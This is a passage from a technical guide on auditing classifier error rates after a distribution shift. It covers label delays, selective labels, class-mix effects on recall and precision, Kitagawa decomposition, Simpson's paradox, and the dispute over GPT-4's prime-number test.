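The simplest remedy is to wait. The auditor picks a follow-up period within which nearly all past labels arrived, say 90 days, and leaves out any case younger than that. The same cut-off has to apply to the pre-shift sample. A fraud discovered there after 200 days should count as undiscovered, since the newer cases have not been followed for that long.

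### Labels only for the cases the model accepted

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If 1,000 applicants would default and the model rejects 700 of them, its true recall for defaulters is 70 per cent. But the only defaulters in the lender's records are the 300 the model approved, so measured recall is zero.

Medical screening can produce the opposite bias. If only patients with a positive scan have a biopsy, the records contain every cancer the model detected but none that it missed, so measured recall is 100 per cent.

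The remedy is to obtain labels for a random share of the cases that normally get none. If the lender approves one rejected applicant in ten at random, it will see about 70 more defaults. Without weights, the model appears to have caught 70 of 370 defaulters, or 19 per cent. Giving each of the 70 a weight of ten restores the true 70 per cent. The drawback is that the lender has to make loans it expects to lose money on, and in screening, some patients with a clear scan would have to undergo a biopsy.

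Prati and de Faria simulated this with labels for every approved case and a tenth of the rejected ones. Estimated recall was on average 43 points too low without weights and 3 points too low with them, although the weighted estimate varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The weights are also only valid if the rejected cases are drawn at random. In another simulation, the ratio of true positives to negatives among the labelled rejected cases was six times what a random draw would give, much as if staff had picked the suspicious ones. Weights calculated as if the draw were random made estimated recall 23 points too high.

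If the lender refuses to approve any rejected applicants, the auditor cannot calculate recall for defaulters without assuming how many of those applicants would have defaulted. The auditor can still compare the default rate among approved applicants, here 300 of 8,400 or 3.6 per cent, before and after the shift.

### Outcomes changed by the model's alerts

When people act on an alert and prevent the harm, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 20 who would. Its recall is 67 per cent and its precision is 40 per cent. If nurses respond to the alerts and prevent 25 of the 40 deteriorations, the records will contain 15 correct alerts, 85 false alarms and 20 misses. Calculated from those records, recall is 43 per cent and precision is 15 per cent. A hospital that starts responding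 faster after a shift, and so prevents more deteriorations, could wrongly conclude that its model has got worse.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened around the same time. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. If the patient's organ function worsened for a reason other than sepsis, the alert has helped create the label that makes it count as correct. The definition also left out septic patients who never received these orders, so cases that both the model and the doctors missed don't count against the model.

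Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have changed doctors' orders and inflated the measured accuracy. As reassurance, they note that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years after the new version went live, and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version. The steady rate is weak evidence, because cases that the alerts prevented could offset cases that they added. Any inflation would also have favoured the new version in the comparison between versions, because doctors saw only its alerts while the old version ran silently.

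The cleanest remedy is to run the model for a while and record its scores without showing them to anyone. The researchers wanted to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. An auditor in that position might withhold a small random share of alerts, if an ethics board agrees, and calculate the error rates from those cases. Another option is to use a label that the staff's response to the alert can't affect, such as a test on blood taken before the alert. Without either, the auditor should at least check whether staff responded to alerts in the same way in both periods.

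### Counting pending cases with probabilities

Labels can take months to arrive, and the model keeps running in the meantime. Prati and de Faria propose a provisional confusion matrix that includes the cases without labels. They convert the model's score for each of these cases into a calibrated probability, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of cases given a probability of 0.7 turn out to be positive. They fit the conversion on cases whose labels have already arrived.

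A pending payment that the model flagged, with a calibrated fraud probability of 0.7, adds 0.7 to the count of caught frauds and 0.3 to the count of false alarms. A payment it didn't flag, with a probability of 0.05, adds 0.05 to the missed frauds and 0.95 to the correct negatives. When a label arrives, a whole count replaces the fractions. Leaving out the weights that Prati and de Faria use to favour recent cases, the matrix is

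$$C = \sum_{\text{labelled}} y_k\,p_k^T + \sum_{\text{pending}} \tilde{y}_k\,p_k^T$$

Here *y<sub>k</sub>* is a column of zeros with a 1 for the true class of case *k*, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the same kind of column for the predicted class, and *ỹ<sub>k</sub>* is the column of calibrated probabilities. The error in *C* is the sum of (*y<sub>k</sub>* − *ỹ<sub>k</sub>*)*p<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>* over the pending cases. If the calibrated probabilities are right on average for those cases, the terms of this sum tend to cancel.

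The researchers tested the method on two real datasets, one of 284,807 card payments and one of 148,517 network traffic records, some of which were attacks. They knew all the labels but hid 90 per cent of those for flagged cases and, in some runs, delayed the rest. The figures below are average errors over 15 runs, in percentage points.

| Data | Delay | Measure | Error using labelled cases only | Error with pending cases counted |
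|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | none | recall | −42.6 | −1.0 |
| Card fraud | random | recall | −41.6 | −14.0 |
| Network attacks | none | recall | −23.5 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks | none | specificity | +3.6 | −7.4 |
| Network attacks | none | precision | −0.1 | −8.9 |

The correction nearly eliminated the error in recall when labels arrived immediately. When labels were delayed, it left a third of the error on the fraud data and made specificity and precision worse on the network data. In one network run that the researchers examined more closely, the probabilities for flagged cases without labels were too low, averaging 0.862 although 96 per cent of these cases were attacks. In simulations where every label eventually arrived but positives took longer, the correction turned an almost unbiased estimate of recall into one that was 5.5 points too high.

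The model's scores need to be calibrated before they are used to estimate precision. On the fraud data, the raw scores gave an estimate about 89 percentage points too high, when true precision was under 1 per cent, because the model was overconfident about the payments it flagged.

The conversion from scores to probabilities is based on labeled cases, and just after a shift most of those cases predate it. If the shift changed the probability that corresponds to a given score, the pending cases will get outdated probabilities, and the provisional matrix will understate the change. The matrix can serve as an early estimate, but the auditor should replace it once the labels arrive.

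### Estimates without labels

Some methods try to estimate performance on new data with no new labels at all. The simplest assumes label shift, which leaves each class's error rate unchanged. Suppose a model had a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate (the share of negatives it wrongly flags) of 0.1 before the shift, and it now flags 26 per cent of new cases. If *q* is the new share of positives, then

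$$0.26 = 0.9q + 0.1(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.26-0.1}{0.9-0.1} = 0.20$$

So 20 per cent of the new cases are positive. The auditor can then calculate a precision of 0.18/0.26, or 69 per cent, and an overall accuracy of 90 per cent. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. The estimate of *q* becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate. If they were 0.5 and 0.4, the divisor would be 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged cases would move the estimate by ten percentage points.

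The calculation takes the old recall and false-positive rate as given, but those are exactly what the audit is meant to test. Other combinations also produce 26 per cent:

| Share of positives | Recall | False-positive rate | Share flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 19% | 26% | 82% |
| 30% | 63% | 10% | 26% | 82% |

In the second row the model raises almost twice as many false alarms per negative case as before, and in the third it misses more than a third of the positives. The share of flagged cases is the same in every row, so the correct row cannot be determined without labels.

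Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that every such method needs an assumption, because labels can change while the inputs stay the same.

Sparse joint shift is a looser assumption than label shift. It allows the class mix and a few input features to change together, as long as the remaining features keep the same distribution for any given combination of label and shifted features. For example, customers might become more likely to leave a company in some states and less likely in others, while the customers who leave in any one state look the same as before. The method searches for weights, based only on the label and a few features, that make the inputs of the old labelled cases match the new ones. The weighted error rate on the old cases then estimates the error rate on the new ones.

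In one test, built to satisfy the assumption, the researchers raised the share of positive results in Covid test records from 40 to 80 per cent among older people and from 40 to 50 per cent among younger ones. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, while a standard label-shift method estimated 26.3 and a covariate-shift method 1.6. On real data from different states and years, the two versions of their method had typical errors of 1.7 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the older methods. The errors tended to grow as more features shifted together, and the method can't work if the unshifted features don't distinguish the classes well enough.

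Under sparse joint shift, a class's recall can change only because the mix of cases within the class changes. For example, recall must stay the same among older people with Covid and among younger people with Covid. The assumption would fail if a new variant caused different symptoms in older patients and the model began to miss those patients.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) relies on the model's confidence instead. It trains a second, simple model to predict whether each classification is correct, using signals such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two. Averaging these predictions over a dataset gives an estimate of accuracy. The filter then applies a statistical test to check that estimated accuracy is no more than a margin *m* lower on the new data than on the old test data, where *m* corresponds to the auditor's tolerance. It passes the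 model only if the test rules out a larger drop, and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

This requires predictions made with a given level of confidence to be right as often on the new data as on the old. Pouget and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee this without knowing how the data have changed, and suggest checking it on a small labelled sample of the new data. Suppose the second model estimates accuracy at 82 per cent on the old data, where it is really 80, and at 78 per cent on the new data, where it is really 70. If the margin allows a drop of 5 points, the model would appear acceptable, because the estimated drop is 4 points, although the true drop is 10. They correct for this by adding the overestimate on the old data (2 points) to the margin and subtracting the overestimate on the new data (8 points). The margin becomes 5 + 2 − 8 = −1, so the model would pass only if its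 estimated accuracy rose by at least a point. It fails because its estimated accuracy fell.

Their experiments left this correction out, yet in nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images of land use, the filter never passed a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. The researchers designed the filter for covariate shift and say it doesn't address label shift. It also tests only overall accuracy. Self-harm notes are so rare that if the Melbourne classifier stopped finding them altogether, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.1 points, and a filter with a margin of two points could pass it.

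## Comparing errors class by class

Once both samples have labels, the auditor can fill in a confusion matrix for each and compare the two matrices row by row. Suppose an insurer's model sorts customers' messages as routine, urgent or fraud. The auditor randomly draws 2,000 messages from before a shift and 2,000 from after it, and runs the same frozen model on all of them.

Before the shift:

| True class | Predicted routine | Predicted urgent | Predicted fraud | Total | Recall |
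|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,440 | 120 | 40 | 1,600 | 90% |
| Urgent | 50 | 240 | 10 | 300 | 80% |
| Fraud | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 | 70% |

After the shift:

| True class | Predicted routine | Predicted urgent | Predicted fraud | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,564 | 110 | 26 | 1,700 | 92% |
| Urgent | 42 | 150 | 8 | 200 | 75% |
| Fraud | 56 | 8 | 36 | 100 | 36% |

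Recall is calculated from the rows. Of the 100 fraudulent messages in each sample, the model caught 70 before the shift and 36 after it, so recall for fraud roughly halved. Recall for urgent messages fell from 80 to 75 per cent, which could be chance in samples of this size, and recall for routine messages rose by two percentage points. Overall accuracy was 87.5 per cent in both samples.

Precision is calculated from the columns. Before the shift, the model put 120 messages in the fraud queue, and 70 of them (58 per cent) were fraud. After the shift, it put 70 messages there, and 36 (51 per cent) were fraud. An investigator working through the queue would see slightly more false alarms per real case, but would have no way of knowing that the model now misses 64 of every 100 frauds.

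### Reading the wrong answers

The cells off the diagonal show where the misclassified messages went.

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud taken for routine | 20 of 100 (20%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| Fraud taken for urgent | 10 of 100 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Urgent taken for routine | 50 of 300 (17%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| Routine taken for fraud | 40 of 1,600 (2.5%) | 26 of 1,700 (1.5%) |

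The auditor should compare the percentages, because the counts also depend on how many messages each class has. The number of urgent messages wrongly sent to the routine queue fell from 50 to 42, but the percentage rose because there were fewer urgent messages overall.

All the extra missed frauds ended up in the routine queue, where the insurer may answer them automatically. In the urgent queue, an employee would have read them promptly. The model may have missed them because fraudsters have started to write like ordinary customers, or because something, such as an input field that now arrives empty, has lowered its fraud score for every message. Only the second explanation would also account for the model mistaking fewer routine messages for fraud. That drop is small, so it is weak evidence, but it gives the auditor a reason to check the input fields before reading the 56 messages one by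 one.

The auditor loses this information by reducing the matrix to fraud against everything else. The smaller table for the post-shift sample would have 36 frauds caught, 64 missed, 34 false alarms and 1,866 correct rejections. As Prati and de Faria point out, such a table shows that a class is losing recall but not which other class its cases are being assigned to.

### What a new class mix does to recall and precision

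The class mix changed along with the errors. Urgent messages fell from 15 to 10 per cent of the total, and routine ones rose from 80 to 85 per cent. Before attributing a worse figure to the model, the auditor needs to know which figures would have changed because of the class mix alone.

Let *π<sub>k</sub>* be the share of cases that belong to class *k*, and *c<sub>kl</sub>* the probability that the model assigns a case of class *k* to class *l*. Each row of the confusion matrix gives estimates of these probabilities for one true class. In a large sample,

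$$\text{recall}_k = \frac{\pi_k c_{kk}}{\pi_k c_{kk} + \pi_k (1-c_{kk})} = c_{kk}, \qquad \text{precision}_k = \frac{\pi_k c_{kk}}{\sum_j \pi_j c_{jk}}$$

The class share cancels out of recall. Precision has the other classes in its denominator, so their shares don't cancel.

Under pure label shift all the *c<sub>kl</sub>* stay the same, which is why methods like those in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) can estimate the share of positives in unlabelled data. It also means that if a class's recall changes by more than chance can explain, an auditor can conclude that the shift wasn't pure label shift. The insurer's fraud recall fell by 34 points, so the new class mix alone can't explain the drop.

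The cancellation holds for one period at a time. Suppose the post-shift sample covers two months, with 400 frauds in the first and 100 in the second, and recall falls from 75 to 50 per cent between them. The pooled recall is 350 of 500, or 70 per cent, which is close to the first month's figure because most of the frauds occurred then. Prati and de Faria describe this problem for running averages and address it by averaging over a fixed number of cases of each class instead of a fixed length of time. An auditor with a dated sample can just report the months separately.

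The auditor can calculate how much the new class mix would have changed precision if the model's error rates had stayed constant. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, rescales a confusion matrix by multiplying all the cases of a class by one number, which changes the size of the class but not the share of its cases that the model gets right. When the insurer's pre-shift matrix is rescaled to the new mix, the urgent queue receives 127.5 of 1,700 routine messages (7.5 per cent), 160 of 200 urgent messages and 10 of 100 frauds. Urgent precision would then be 160 out of 297.5, or 53.8 per cent.

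| Class | Precision before | Expected from the new mix alone | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95.4% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Urgent | 64.9% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Fraud | 58.3% | 58.7% | 51.4% |

Precision fell by nine points for urgent messages and seven for fraud. The new mix accounts for the whole urgent drop. Urgent precision is in fact slightly higher than expected from the new mix alone, because the model now sends a smaller share of routine messages to the urgent queue. The new mix would have left fraud precision almost unchanged, so that drop comes from changes in the model's error rates. An auditor who ranked the classes by lost precision would have wrongly investigated the urgent queue before the fraud queue.

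Most of the popular summary scores also depend on the class mix. Opitz checked several, including F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and two measures of agreement, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, and all of them can change when only the class mix does. Kappa and the Matthews coefficient can even rise when the model makes an additional mistake. With *n* classes, a change of mix can move the plain average of the class precisions by almost 1 − 1/*n*, which is 67 percentage points for three classes, but it doesn't change macro-averaged recall.

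Researchers use "macro F1" for two formulas, one that averages the F1 scores of the classes and one that combines average precision with average recall. On the same confusion matrix, the results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opitz read 42 papers on language-processing classification contests and found a formula for the metric in fewer than a quarter of them. An auditor who copies a pre-shift macro F1 from an old report and computes the post-shift one with current software may therefore be comparing two quantities. Recomputing both from the matrices with the same formula avoids this. When there are only a few classes, Opitz recommends reporting recall for each one, because recall carries over best to data with a different mix of classes.

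Opitz also forecasts precision for unlabelled data with the label-shift calculation described earlier: a class's old recall times its expected share of the new data, divided by the share of cases that the model assigns to it. For the insurer's fraud class that gives

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.05}{0.035} = 1.00$$

since 5 per cent of the messages are fraud and the model flags 3.5 per cent. The forecast is perfect precision, and the truth is 51 per cent. Still, a forecast of 100 per cent for a class that used to reach 58 is a strong hint that the old recall no longer holds.

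### Specificity with three or more classes

Label shift doesn't change specificity when there are two classes, because each class's specificity is the other class's recall. With three or more classes, specificity is the share of all cases outside a class that the model correctly doesn't assign to it, so it can change when label shift changes the mix of classes among those cases.

Prati and de Faria give an example with classes A, B and C, in which the model gets three quarters of each class right. It takes the remaining quarter of A for B, of B for C, and of C for A. In a sample of 800, their example looks like this:

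| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True cases of A, B, C | 400, 200, 200 | 400, 100, 300 |
| A correctly assigned to A | 300 | 300 |
| C wrongly assigned to A | 50 | 75 |
| Recall of A | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Specificity of A | 350/400 = 7/8 | 325/400 = 13/16 |
| Precision of A | 300/350 = 6/7 | 300/375 = 4/5 |

The model hasn't changed, and neither has class A or its share. Some of the Bs, which the model never takes for A, have given way to Cs, which it often does. The general formula is

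$$\text{specificity}_j = \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_j}\,(1-c_{kj})$$

The fraction is class *k*'s share of all examples outside class *j*. Specificity therefore doesn't change if class *j* grows or shrinks while the other classes keep the same relative proportions. It also doesn't change if the model mistakes every other class for *j* equally often. Otherwise, it can change with the class proportions.

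This can produce a wrong automated diagnosis. Prati and de Faria's method splits a change in F1 into a part due to the class's own share and a part due to the model, using recall and specificity to represent the model. In the example, F1 for class A falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method attributes the whole drop to the model. When Prati and de Faria used the full rows of the confusion matrix instead, the part attributed to the model was correctly zero. Watching recall and specificity is therefore sound for two classes, but with more than two the auditor should compare whole rows.

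### Classes with no cases in one sample

Suppose the insurer also has a class for legal threats, which make up one message in 1,000. A random sample of 2,000 messages contains two of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or 13.5 per cent. If the sample contains none, recall for the class is zero divided by zero. Some software replaces this with 0 without warning, which would look like total failure after the shift, while replacing it with 1 would look like perfect recall. The right entry is "no cases", with no recall or change in recall calculated.

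Averages over classes should also cover the same classes before and after the shift. In the insurer's case, average recall over the two classes other than fraud fell from 85 to 83.5 per cent. If the post-shift sample had contained no fraud, comparing that 83.5 per cent with the pre-shift average for all three classes, 80 per cent, would make recall appear to have improved.

A larger sample makes an empty class less likely. A random sample of *n* cases misses a class with share *p* with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so keeping the risk of missing legal threats below 1 per cent takes about 4,600 messages. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but rare events often come in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated two rare classes that each made up about 8 per cent of all cases but arrived in bursts. Under the formula, fewer than 1 per cent of windows of 60 consecutive cases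 would lack a given class, but 58 per cent did in the simulation. For something like organised fraud, spreading the sample over more weeks may help more than labelling extra messages from the same week.

One or two cases of a class are barely more useful than none for comparing error rates. If the model catches the only legal threat before the shift and misses the only one after it, recall for that class drops from 100 per cent to 0. Percentages should always appear with their counts.

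### Retired classes

A class can also vanish because the thing it describes is no longer there. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person in an old silver mine in Germany from a smartphone's readings of the Earth's magnetic field, which the surrounding rock distorts slightly. Each of the 95 classes was a stretch of tunnel about 25 metres long, usually combined with a walking direction. The researchers returned after 34 months with a newer phone and ran the unchanged models again, but they could enter only part of the mine, which left 42 classes.

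They scored the models by macro-averaged precision. For the best type of input, the median score of 63 models was 0.656 in the original tests and 0.187 over all 95 classes on the new recordings, a drop of 47 points. But 53 of those classes were stretches of tunnel that nobody walked through in the new recordings. Precision for a class with no true cases can't be above zero, since every assignment to it is wrong, so including the missing classes multiplied the score for the other 42 by 42/95. Over those 42 classes alone, the score was 0.422, so half of the apparent drop came from including the missing classes.

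Leaving out the missing classes hides some errors, because a case wrongly assigned to an absent class doesn't lower the precision of any class that is present. One group of models assigned 41 per cent of its predictions to places the researchers never visited. Its precision over the 42 classes was 0.355, slightly higher than the roughly 0.34 of two other groups, yet it got only 23 per cent of the cases right, compared with 31 per cent for the others. Platte and colleagues therefore insist on reporting the share of predictions that go to absent classes alongside the score. Recall would have counted these errors, because a case assigned to an absent class is a miss for its true class.

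### New classes and classes the model never learned

Now suppose a new law lets customers demand a copy of their data, and the insurer opens a fourth queue for these requests. The post-shift sample contains 60 of them and 2,000 other messages. The model can only assign messages to the original three queues, so its recall for the new class is zero by construction. This recall has no earlier figure to compare with, and averaging it into the results would wrongly suggest that the model had got worse at something.

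Dropping the 60 requests would be wrong too, because the model still sends each one to a queue. The auditor can give them their own row with no matching column. If the model sent 45 to routine, 13 to urgent and 2 to fraud, the urgent queue has 13 extra false alarms and its precision falls from 56 to 53 per cent. The row also shows the insurer where to look for these requests until someone retrains the model.

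A related case is a class that was in the training data but the model never learned to recognise. If recall for that class was 3 per cent before the shift, recall can't fall by more than three points, so the class will pass any audit that measures only changes. The report should list such a class as failing in both periods.

### Changed class definitions

Sometimes a reorganisation changes what the classes mean but keeps their names, or the operator merges classes. Suppose that after the shift the insurer combines urgent and fraud messages into one "priority" queue. The model is now correct on a message of either kind if it gave either label. That makes it correct on 150 + 8 + 8 + 36 = 202 of the 300 priority messages in the post-shift sample, or 67 per cent. Merging the same cells of the pre-shift matrix gives 330 of 400, so the like-for-like change is from 82.5 to 67 per cent. Comparing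 the 67 per cent with the old 80 per cent for urgent alone would be meaningless.

An auditor can merge classes using only the confusion matrix, but splitting a class requires new labels. If the insurer divides "routine" into billing and address changes, someone has to relabel the old messages.

Merging classes can also match a model's answers to a coarser set of labels. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers with ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes on video frames labelled with 30 broad ones. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns into a hierarchy, to find which narrow classes fall under each broad one, so that any breed of dog counts as "dog". Confusing two breeds is then no longer an error, which is fine as long as the auditor scores both samples this way.

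In the mine, the class definitions changed by accident. Someone had removed the physical markers after the first visit, so the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks. They also walked part of the loop against the original numbering, so they reversed the direction labels there and shifted them by one marker to avoid counting correct predictions as errors.

The boundaries between stretches remained uncertain. When the team accepted a neighbouring stretch as correct, the score rose from 0.422 to 0.636, close to the original 0.656. This rule is generous, so the higher score may understate how much worse the models had got. In the models the team checked for this, 28 per cent of wrong answers were in a neighbouring stretch, and random guessing would have put 14 per cent there. The researchers conclude that changes in the magnetic signatures lowered the score by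 between 2 and 23 points, and they defend only the upper figure. That figure compares an average over 95 classes with an average over 42, so the real loss could be larger if the reachable stretches were easier than the rest in the original tests.

### When the loss is spread across classes

A drop in accuracy doesn't have to come from a single failed class. Shankar and colleagues looked for such a class and mostly didn't find one. They took 1,109 video frames and, for each, collected frames within about 0.3 seconds of it that human reviewers judged to look the same. They then compared a model's accuracy on the original frames with its accuracy on the neighbour of each frame where it did worst.

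Their best model lost 14.4 points overall, and the median loss across the 30 classes was 14.0 points. If a few bad classes had caused the whole drop, the typical class would have lost little and the median would have been close to zero. Lions and monkeys were particularly hard, but most classes got worse. On a second set of videos the overall loss was 8.9 points and the median class loss 6.7, so there the damage was somewhat less even. (The accuracies elsewhere in the paper imply overall losses of 14.6 and 8.2 points, which doesn't change the picture.)

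This way of measuring the loss makes an even spread more likely, though. Choosing the worst of up to 20 neighbouring frames can hardly improve the result for any class, so almost every class will show some loss. In an ordinary before-and-after audit, some classes may gain while others lose, as the insurer's did. The median also needs a fair number of classes with enough cases in each. The second set of videos had only four frames of zebras, so one more error changes accuracy by 25 points. With the insurer's three classes, the median loss is five points, which doesn't show the 34-point drop in fraud.

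When nearly every class loses a similar amount, the auditor should first look for something that affects all inputs, such as a new camera or a change in preprocessing. When one class loses 34 points and another gains two, the auditor should start with the messages in the class that lost 34.

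## Why overall accuracy can mislead

The insurer's model classified 87.5 per cent of messages correctly both before and after the shift, although its recall for fraud fell from 70 to 36 per cent. It made 250 mistakes in each sample of 2,000 messages. Before the shift, 160 were on routine messages, 60 on urgent ones and 30 on fraud. Afterwards, the figures were 136, 50 and 64. Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it did not change when the model missed 34 more frauds but made 34 fewer mistakes on other messages.

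Macro-averaged recall fell from 80.0 to 67.7 per cent. Overall accuracy and macro-averaged recall are both averages of the same three class recalls, but fraud has a weight of 5 per cent in the first and 33 per cent in the second. If the model had stopped catching any fraud and nothing else had changed, overall accuracy would have dropped by only 3.5 points.

### Splitting the change into class mix and recall

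Overall accuracy can change because the class mix changed or because the model's recall on individual classes changed. Demographers have the same problem with death rates, since a country with many old people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of every age are less likely to die there. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two effects.

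Write *π<sub>k</sub>* and *r<sub>k</sub>* for the share and recall of class *k* before the shift, and *π′<sub>k</sub>* and *r′<sub>k</sub>* for the same quantities after it. Overall accuracy is the sum of share times recall, so class *k* contributes *π′<sub>k</sub>r′<sub>k</sub>* − *π<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>* to the change. The obvious way to split this is to change the share while holding recall at its old value, and then change recall while holding the share at its old value. That leaves a remainder:

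$$\pi'_k r'_k - \pi_k r_k = (\pi'_k-\pi_k)\,r_k + \pi_k\,(r'_k-r_k) + (\pi'_k-\pi_k)(r'_k-r_k)$$

The last term is zero unless both the share and the recall change, so it belongs to neither cause alone. Kitagawa's method gives half of it to each. This replaces the old recall in the first term with the average of the old and new recalls, and the old share in the second term with the average share. Summing over the classes gives

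$$\Delta A = \sum_k (\pi'_k-\pi_k)\,\frac{r_k+r'_k}{2} + \sum_k (r'_k-r_k)\,\frac{\pi_k+\pi'_k}{2}$$

The first sum is the effect of the class mix and the second is the effect of the recalls. For the insurer, in percentage points:

| Class | Change in share | Mean recall | Mix effect | Change in recall | Mean share | Recall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | +5 | 91% | +4.550 | +2 | 82.5% | +1.650 |
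| Urgent | −5 | 77.5% | −3.875 | −5 | 12.5% | −0.625 |
| Fraud | 0 | 53% | 0 | −34 | 5% | −1.700 |
| Total | | | +0.675 | | | −0.675 |

The new mix raised accuracy by 0.675 points and the new recalls lowered it by the same amount, so the two effects cancelled out. The total recall effect also badly understates the drop in fraud recall, because the two-point gain on routine messages offsets nearly all of the effect of the 34-point loss on fraud. An auditor therefore needs to check the individual rows as well as the totals.

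The separate mix effects are harder to interpret, because any class whose share grows has a positive effect. The changes in share add up to zero, so the auditor can subtract the same figure from every mean recall without changing the total. Subtracting the overall accuracy, 87.5 per cent, leaves +0.175 points for routine messages and +0.5 for urgent ones. Accuracy rose mostly because the insurer received fewer urgent messages, which the model misclassifies more often than average.

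Splitting the remainder equally between the mix and the recalls is a convention. Without it, the figures would be +0.5 points for the mix, −0.85 for the recalls and +0.35 for their interaction. The formula also does not identify causes. A single event, such as a new kind of scam, might both increase the number of frauds and make them harder to recognise, and the formula would assign part of its effect to the mix and part to the recalls.

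### Simpson's paradox

Suppose the shift had left all three recalls at their old values, but the mix had moved to 60 per cent routine, 25 per cent urgent and 15 per cent fraud. Overall accuracy would be

$$0.60 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 80\% + 0.15 \times 70\% = 84.5\%$$

which is a fall of three points, even though the model handles no class worse than before.

Now suppose that every recall also rose by one point, to 91, 81 and 71 per cent. Overall accuracy would be 85.5 per cent, still two points below the original 87.5. In Kitagawa's terms, the mix effect is −3 points and the recall effect is +1. The model does better on every class but worse overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling the groups reverses a comparison that comes out the same way in each one.

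The reversal happens only when the mix of messages shifts towards classes with lower recall. Here, the share of routine messages, where recall is 90 per cent, fell by 20 percentage points, and the combined share of urgent and fraud messages, where recall averages 75 per cent, rose by the same amount. That shift lowers accuracy by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, so accuracy would still fall if recall rose uniformly by less than 3 points. If all the classes had the same recall, changing the mix would not affect accuracy.

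Both figures are correct. The insurer's staff would have to correct 145 misrouted messages per 1,000 instead of 125, but a manager who replaced the model for that reason would be blaming it for an increase caused by a harder mix of messages.

The reverse case, in which overall accuracy rises while the model gets worse, is more dangerous because few people investigate an improvement. If the mix were 95 per cent routine, 4 per cent urgent and 1 per cent fraud, the model could lose one percentage point of recall in every class and its overall accuracy would still rise to 88.4 per cent.

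Pooled medical statistics have the same weakness. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) recount in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* that the ages of people with Covid kept changing during the pandemic, which confounded estimates of how much mortality had improved. If the average patient gets younger, the death rate can fall even if treatment hasn't improved. Averages can also mislead within a single class, when the model fails for one group in that class.

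### The GPT-4 prime-number dispute

A widely publicised claim that a model had got worse depended on the class mix of the test questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the paper went viral.

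The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The reported accuracy was therefore only the recall for primes, one of the two classes. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ran the same versions on 500 composite numbers from the same range as the original numbers (1,000 to 20,000), each a product of two primes. They left out any number with a factor below 30 so that the model could not find the answer from the last digit. The March version called almost all the numbers prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing, that neither was better, and that the usual guess had changed from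 prime to composite.

Chen and colleagues later revised their paper, adding 500 composites drawn at random from the same range. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The June model labelled 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite. It was correct on 99.8 per cent of the composites but only 2.4 per cent of the primes, the same rate on primes as in the paper's first version. If the March model's accuracy on primes was also unchanged, it must have been correct on about 70 per cent of the composites, because the two rates average 84.0 per cent.

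Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version recognised hardly any composites, far below that 70 per cent, but the two groups tested very different composites. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, and only about one in twenty meets Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions. Chen and colleagues print March answers that correctly rule out 16,450 as prime because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. Another answer wrongly describes 4,323 as not divisible by 3. A model that detects the easiest factors and labels every other number prime would produce roughly both sets of results, although neither group tested this explanation.

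The two groups agree that the June version answers "composite" almost regardless of the number. Neither group's data support the idea that GPT-4 went from near-perfect to hopeless at telling primes from composites. They disagree about how good the March version was. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers in full and found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model typically listed the possible divisors and then stated that none worked, without doing the divisions. They admit that the line between carrying out a procedure and pretending to is unclear.

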